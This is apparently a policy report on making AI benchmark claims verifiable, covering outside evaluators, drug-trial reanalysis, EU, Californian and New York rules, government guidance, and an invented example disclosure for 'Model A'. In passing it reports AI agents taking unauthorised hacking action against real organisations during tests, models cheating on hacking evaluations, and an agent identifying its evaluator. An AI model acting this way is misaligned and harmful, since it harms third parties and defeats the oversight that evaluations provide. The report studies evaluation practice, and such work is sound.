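The playbook's proposed requirements for standards cover the system, budget, elicitation and validity checks in detail, but they don't include who paid the evaluator or whether the developer could change the report. Readers need these facts as much as the technical settings because OpenAI is one of the companies under evaluation. *Audit Cards* has categories that cover them, and a good standard would combine these categories with the playbook's requirements.

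Held-out items need protection from the developer as well as from the public. Truong and colleagues point to the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps its test images private, often even after an evaluation ends. Companies submit their software to NIST, so the images never have to leave NIST's computers. A frontier developer is unlikely to hand over its model, because the model is its most valuable secret. Evaluators could more realistically use a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions, and regularly replace items that the developer's servers have received.

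### Reanalysis of drug trials

Companies that apply to sell a new drug in the US normally submit data on each patient to the FDA, whose statisticians can redo the company's analysis and try others without repeating the trial. The nearest equivalents for a benchmark are the item-by-item results and transcripts. With these, an evaluator could recalculate a score under a different scoring rule, count the unfinished items or look for leaked answers, at a small fraction of the cost of new runs.

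*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses of trial data in a search of the medical literature. Thirteen of these (35%) led to a different conclusion from the original analysis about which patients doctors should treat. Nine implied treating more patients, one implied treating fewer, and three implied treating different ones.

The 35% does not mean that a third of all trials reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers are more likely to reanalyse a trial when they doubt it or have a new question, and more likely to publish if the answer changes. The reanalyses often used different statistical methods or definitions of the outcome, so some disagreements came from those choices rather than from errors. Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent teams, which suggests that outsiders rarely used or obtained the data.

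After years of dispute over Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, the drug's manufacturer let an independent team analyse the patient-level data. With that access, Le Noury and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Restoring Study 329* that the drug was not effective for these patients and that it increased harms. Their reanalysis appeared 14 years after the original paper. If reanalysing a benchmark result took even one year, the developer would usually have replaced the model by then, so evaluators would need access to the logs at launch.

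### Dependence, cost, leaks and mistakes

An evaluator that needs a company's permission may soften its criticism to keep its access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, so it would lose much of its work if they all stopped. METR's experience with Anthropic is fairly reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But this was one company's choice, and there is no comparable record for companies that refuse all outside inspection. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if a developer could not withdraw access after an unfavourable report.

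Cost is a smaller obstacle for repeat tests than for inspection. At the median prices, AISI's 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in model usage, far less than the five months of work on the network. METR's assessment took about half a person-year. An evaluator could not inspect every score in every model report that thoroughly, but it could pick a few at random after the report came out. The developer would then have a reason to keep good records for all its scores, because it would not know which ones the evaluator will choose.

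Evaluators can also leak what they see. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers can reasonably limit which material leaves their offices. METR's work at Anthropic suggests a compromise, in which the evaluator works on the company's premises with the company's equipment and takes away only its conclusions and the evidence cleared for publication.

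Finally, evaluators make mistakes, some more serious than a wrong score. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its testing environment. AISI also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so an evaluator who doesn't examine transcripts may well certify a score the model didn't earn. In another experiment, an AI agent inside AISI's supposedly isolated environment worked out which organisation was running it. A model that can do this might behave differently for an evaluator than for a customer.

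An outside score therefore needs the same disclosures as a developer's. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For example, if AISI let a second institute run the same models on a corrected version of its network, readers would learn how much the setup error had helped the models.

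## What official rules require and what a full disclosure looks like

The main official rules on frontier AI do not require developers to publish the settings behind ordinary benchmark scores. The binding rules in the EU, California and (from January 2027) New York concern severe risks, such as biological weapons and large-scale hacking. Government institutes have published advice that also covers ordinary scores, but following it is voluntary.

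| Document | Binding? | Tests covered | Who sees the details | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is. The code is a voluntary way to comply | Those relevant to systemic risks | The Commission's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most | Orders, fines, restriction or recall of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, in summary | Civil penalties |
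| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | The public and a state office | Civil penalties |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, and still a draft | Automated benchmarks of any kind | Whoever the tester chooses | Nothing |
| International Network's best practice | No | Automated tests, mainly of capability | Whoever the tester chooses | Nothing |
| Canadian note on what to share | No | Any test of a model or AI system | More detail for trusted bodies than for the public | Nothing |

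### The European code

The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) explains how a company can do this. Every company that signs its safety chapter must examine four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale hacking, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A score in school mathematics would normally fall outside the code. A software engineering score might be relevant to hacking, but the company is the first to judge whether it is.

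The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. For tests relevant to a systemic risk, the report must contain all the results and explain how the signatory ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's performance. It must compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where these apply. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the signatory cannot pick only flattering ones.

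The requirement to report all relevant results directly addresses selective reporting. But signatories do not have to report the share of test items that appeared in the training data, or file a time-stamped plan for each test. Samwald and colleagues mention keeping test data out of training only as an example of how a company might show that a test is sound.

When a company updates its model report, it must add a dated list of what changed and why. A similar rule for launch posts would have required OpenAI to disclose which of GPT-6 Astra's scores it had altered.

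An ordinary benchmark can affect how much of the code applies to a model. A signatory can skip outside evaluation and the public summary if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which gives the company a reason to accept low scores. To counter this, the code requires elicitation at least as good as a malicious user could manage. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

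The public sees much less than the AI Office. A company has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. But if outside evaluators test a model after its release, the company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If discussions are not enough, it can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's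 *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

The first enforcement effort concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The Office then requested information on several subjects, including external evaluation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open in December or January, although lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches because it exempts research. The Commission has given little sign yet of how it would treat an incomplete account of a benchmark.

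### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to DLA Piper (2025), every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. ZwillGen puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue and notes that a model card can serve as the report.

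Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public report with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The EU's regulator gets detailed results and methods, while Californians get a summary that may leave out the harness, the number of attempts and the margin of error.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, for example if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A misleading coding score would rarely count. General laws against false advertising might cover it, but they don't list the settings a developer must disclose.

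Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without strong requirements for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its argument is convincing for test results, because an official who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the company reported the best of ten attempts.

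New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk explains that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risks, and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

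The final version of New York's law is closer to California's than the original bill was. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules. The department might be able to use it to specify what a developer has to state about each safety test.

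### Advice from government institutes

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest the US government has come to a general standard for benchmark scores. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. One of the draft's three main sections covers analysis and reporting. NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December.

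The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 document for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests but leaves the interpretation of results and most problems specific to testing agents to other guidance. Its record-keeping advice, which would also be useful to developers, is to keep complete logs, record the exact version of the test code, and label each run as debugging, development or final. An inspector could then count the full runs that came before the published one.

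The most general advice comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises both developers and outside evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the result, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also wants a confidence interval with almost every score, since a model that gets 87 out of 100 questions right may be no better than one that gets 83.

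### The completed record for Model A

Suppose the company behind the claim "Model A scores 62%, Model B 58%" publishes a full record. The benchmark has 200 software repairs, so Model A solved 124 and Model B solved 116. All details in the table are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A: version of 12 November, the same one that customers get. Model B: the version on sale that day. Safeguards on for both |
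| Items and scoring | All 200 items of the public benchmark, version 1.2. A program tests each repair. A university owns the benchmark, and the company did not fund it |
| Training exposure | Model A: a search for exact and reworded copies flagged 40 items. On first attempts, it solved 34 of these and 74 of the other 160. Exposure to source documents: unknown, not checked. Model B: unknown, because its training data are private |
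| Elicitation | Same scaffold, tools and reasoning effort for both, one hour per attempt, no web access. The company tried 12 prompts for Model A on separate practice items and one for Model B |
| Attempts and uncertainty | Model A: four attempts, any success counts, 124 solved. First attempt only, 108 solved. Model B: one attempt, 116 solved. On first attempts, Model A alone solved 22 items and Model B alone solved 30 |
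| Comparison point | The company ran Model B itself. Model B solved 24 of the 40 flagged items and 92 of the others |
| All results run | 20 benchmarks. Model A led on 6 and Model B on 14. The launch page shows only the 6 |
| Changes from plan | The plan of 1 November specified first attempts only. On 15 November, after seeing the scores, the company switched to four attempts for Model A |
| Outside check | An evaluator paid by the company reran 50 random items once per model and got within two items of the original results. It also inspected the logs for all 20 benchmarks, but not the training data |

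The entry on attempts shows that the ranking reverses when only first attempts count, with Model A scoring 54% and Model B 58%. Model B's lead has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so neither model is clearly better. According to the entry on changes, the company planned to compare first attempts and gave Model A extra attempts only after that model fell behind.

Training exposure makes Model A look worse still. It solved 85% of the items that the search flagged but only 46% of the others. Model B did about equally well on both groups, with 60% and 57.5%, which suggests that the flagged items are not just easier. On the 160 unflagged items, Model B leads by 11 points. If Model A alone solved 10 of these and Model B alone solved 28, the margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This lead does not prove that Model B is the better programmer, because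 it might have trained on some of these items too, but the results no longer support the original claim that Model A is ahead.

Model B leads on 14 of the 20 benchmarks in the full list, while the launch page includes only benchmarks where Model A leads. Two equally good models would split 20 benchmarks at least this unevenly about one time in nine, so the full list alone does not show that Model B is better overall.

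The elicitation entry shows that the company tried more prompts for its own Model A than for Model B, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why Model A scored lower. A fair headline would be "Model A solves 54% at the first attempt and 62% within four, while Model B solves 58% at the first attempt". It should also mention the 40 flagged items.

### When the comparison is with people

Companies often compare their models with people as well as with other models. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting the human tests used in these comparisons. The paper reviews 115 published human baselines against the checklist and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

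Suppose the launch page also claims that Model A outperforms professional engineers, who score 50%. Readers would need to know who the engineers were, how the company recruited them, which items they tried, and how much time and help they had. In this invented case, the company recruited ten engineers from its own staff and gave each four different items, with half an hour per item. They solved 20 of the 40 items.

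On its first attempts, Model A solved 21 of the same 40 items with a limit of one hour. The claim therefore depends on a difference of one item, and the model had twice as long as the engineers. With 40 items, the human score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between engineers. The company could report that the two scores were similar under these conditions, but not that the model outperforms professionals.

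### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Most of Model A's entries would not help a developer's competitors, because the number of attempts or the list of benchmarks reveals little about how to build a better model. Developers may still object to a full record, since the code of a scaffold might be valuable to competitors. An attestation is a good solution there, because an evaluator can confirm, without publishing the code, that the company gave both models the same scaffold and described it fairly.

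Signatories to the EU code must already explain their elicitation to the AI Office and may redact only what national security laws require, so they must have this information in writing, at least for tests of systemic risk. If a company knows the answer, writing only "unknown" would mislead readers, so it should add that the information is confidential, as the form by Angulo and colleagues requires. If a test plan would reveal an unannounced model, the company only needs to withhold it until launch day.

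Some details could also help people cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has proposed three audiences for information about tests of biological capabilities. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* allows exceptions when a result is itself dangerous, but generally divides the information as follows.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
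| The public | Research question, models tested, an example task, main findings and limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods, and techniques such as scaffolding and further training |
| Those responsible for protecting the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

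The Frontier Model Forum would normally publish full methods and results for public benchmarks, even in biology, so a developer has little basis for claiming that the same information is too dangerous to publish for a mathematics test.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish details of elicitation. Many were in favor, but too few agreed to put the details in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the hours of effort or the general type of tools instead. Its members have a commercial interest in secrecy, but that is probably not the only reason for the restriction, since the trusted networks can include competing developers.

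Some of the experts also wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because outsiders need to check whether the testers tried hard enough to find the ability. The details are also less likely to help an attacker if the model does lack it.

An attestation by a government institute works well for hazardous details. ISED likewise proposes sharing sensitive material with governments and evaluation networks under appropriate controls. A delay can work for vulnerabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months. An "unknown" entry isn't useful for withheld information, since the developer knows what it is withholding.

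### Leaked items, cost and box-ticking

Model A's record reveals no test items, so publishing it would not spoil the benchmark. Disclosing sample items is riskier when a test is small. If a private test has 33 questions, the five random samples that the EU code requires could expose about 15% of it, though only to the AI Office.

ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of test items, because developers could use published ones to generate similar training material. Some official testing already relies on secrecy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that process images as well as text. An attestation can provide assurance about the quality of hidden items, and the test's owner can publish them after retiring it. A developer should enter "unknown" if it can't tell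 whether its training data contained the documents the questions were based on.

The objection that disclosure is too expensive is stronger for some fields than for others. Testers who keep proper logs can fill in the model version, attempts and settings in minutes, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for chemical and biological tests. Searching the training data, recruiting people for a comparison and commissioning an outside check are much more expensive. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to the system's risk and impact, and the EU code lets small companies give less detail.

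A developer that can't afford a check can enter "unknown, not checked". It could also publish the basic settings at launch and the more expensive evidence later. The EU code similarly lets the AI Office accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. But a claim should not appear before the evidence it depends on. If the developer has not yet tested any engineers, it can't claim at launch that Model A outperforms them.

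The hardest objection to answer is that companies could treat disclosure as box-ticking and fill in every field with vague or false statements. The randomised trials in medicine found little benefit from checklists when nobody compared them with the papers. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming.

An attestation is the best remedy, provided the evaluator chooses which entries to compare with the logs. Developers could enter "unknown" just to complete the form, so they should have to explain each use. If a company enters "not checked" for the same field at every launch, customers can treat the omission as deliberate and give its scores less weight. A delay would help only if someone used the time to check the record. For example, a benchmark's owner could refuse to list a score until an evaluator had compared the entries with the logs.
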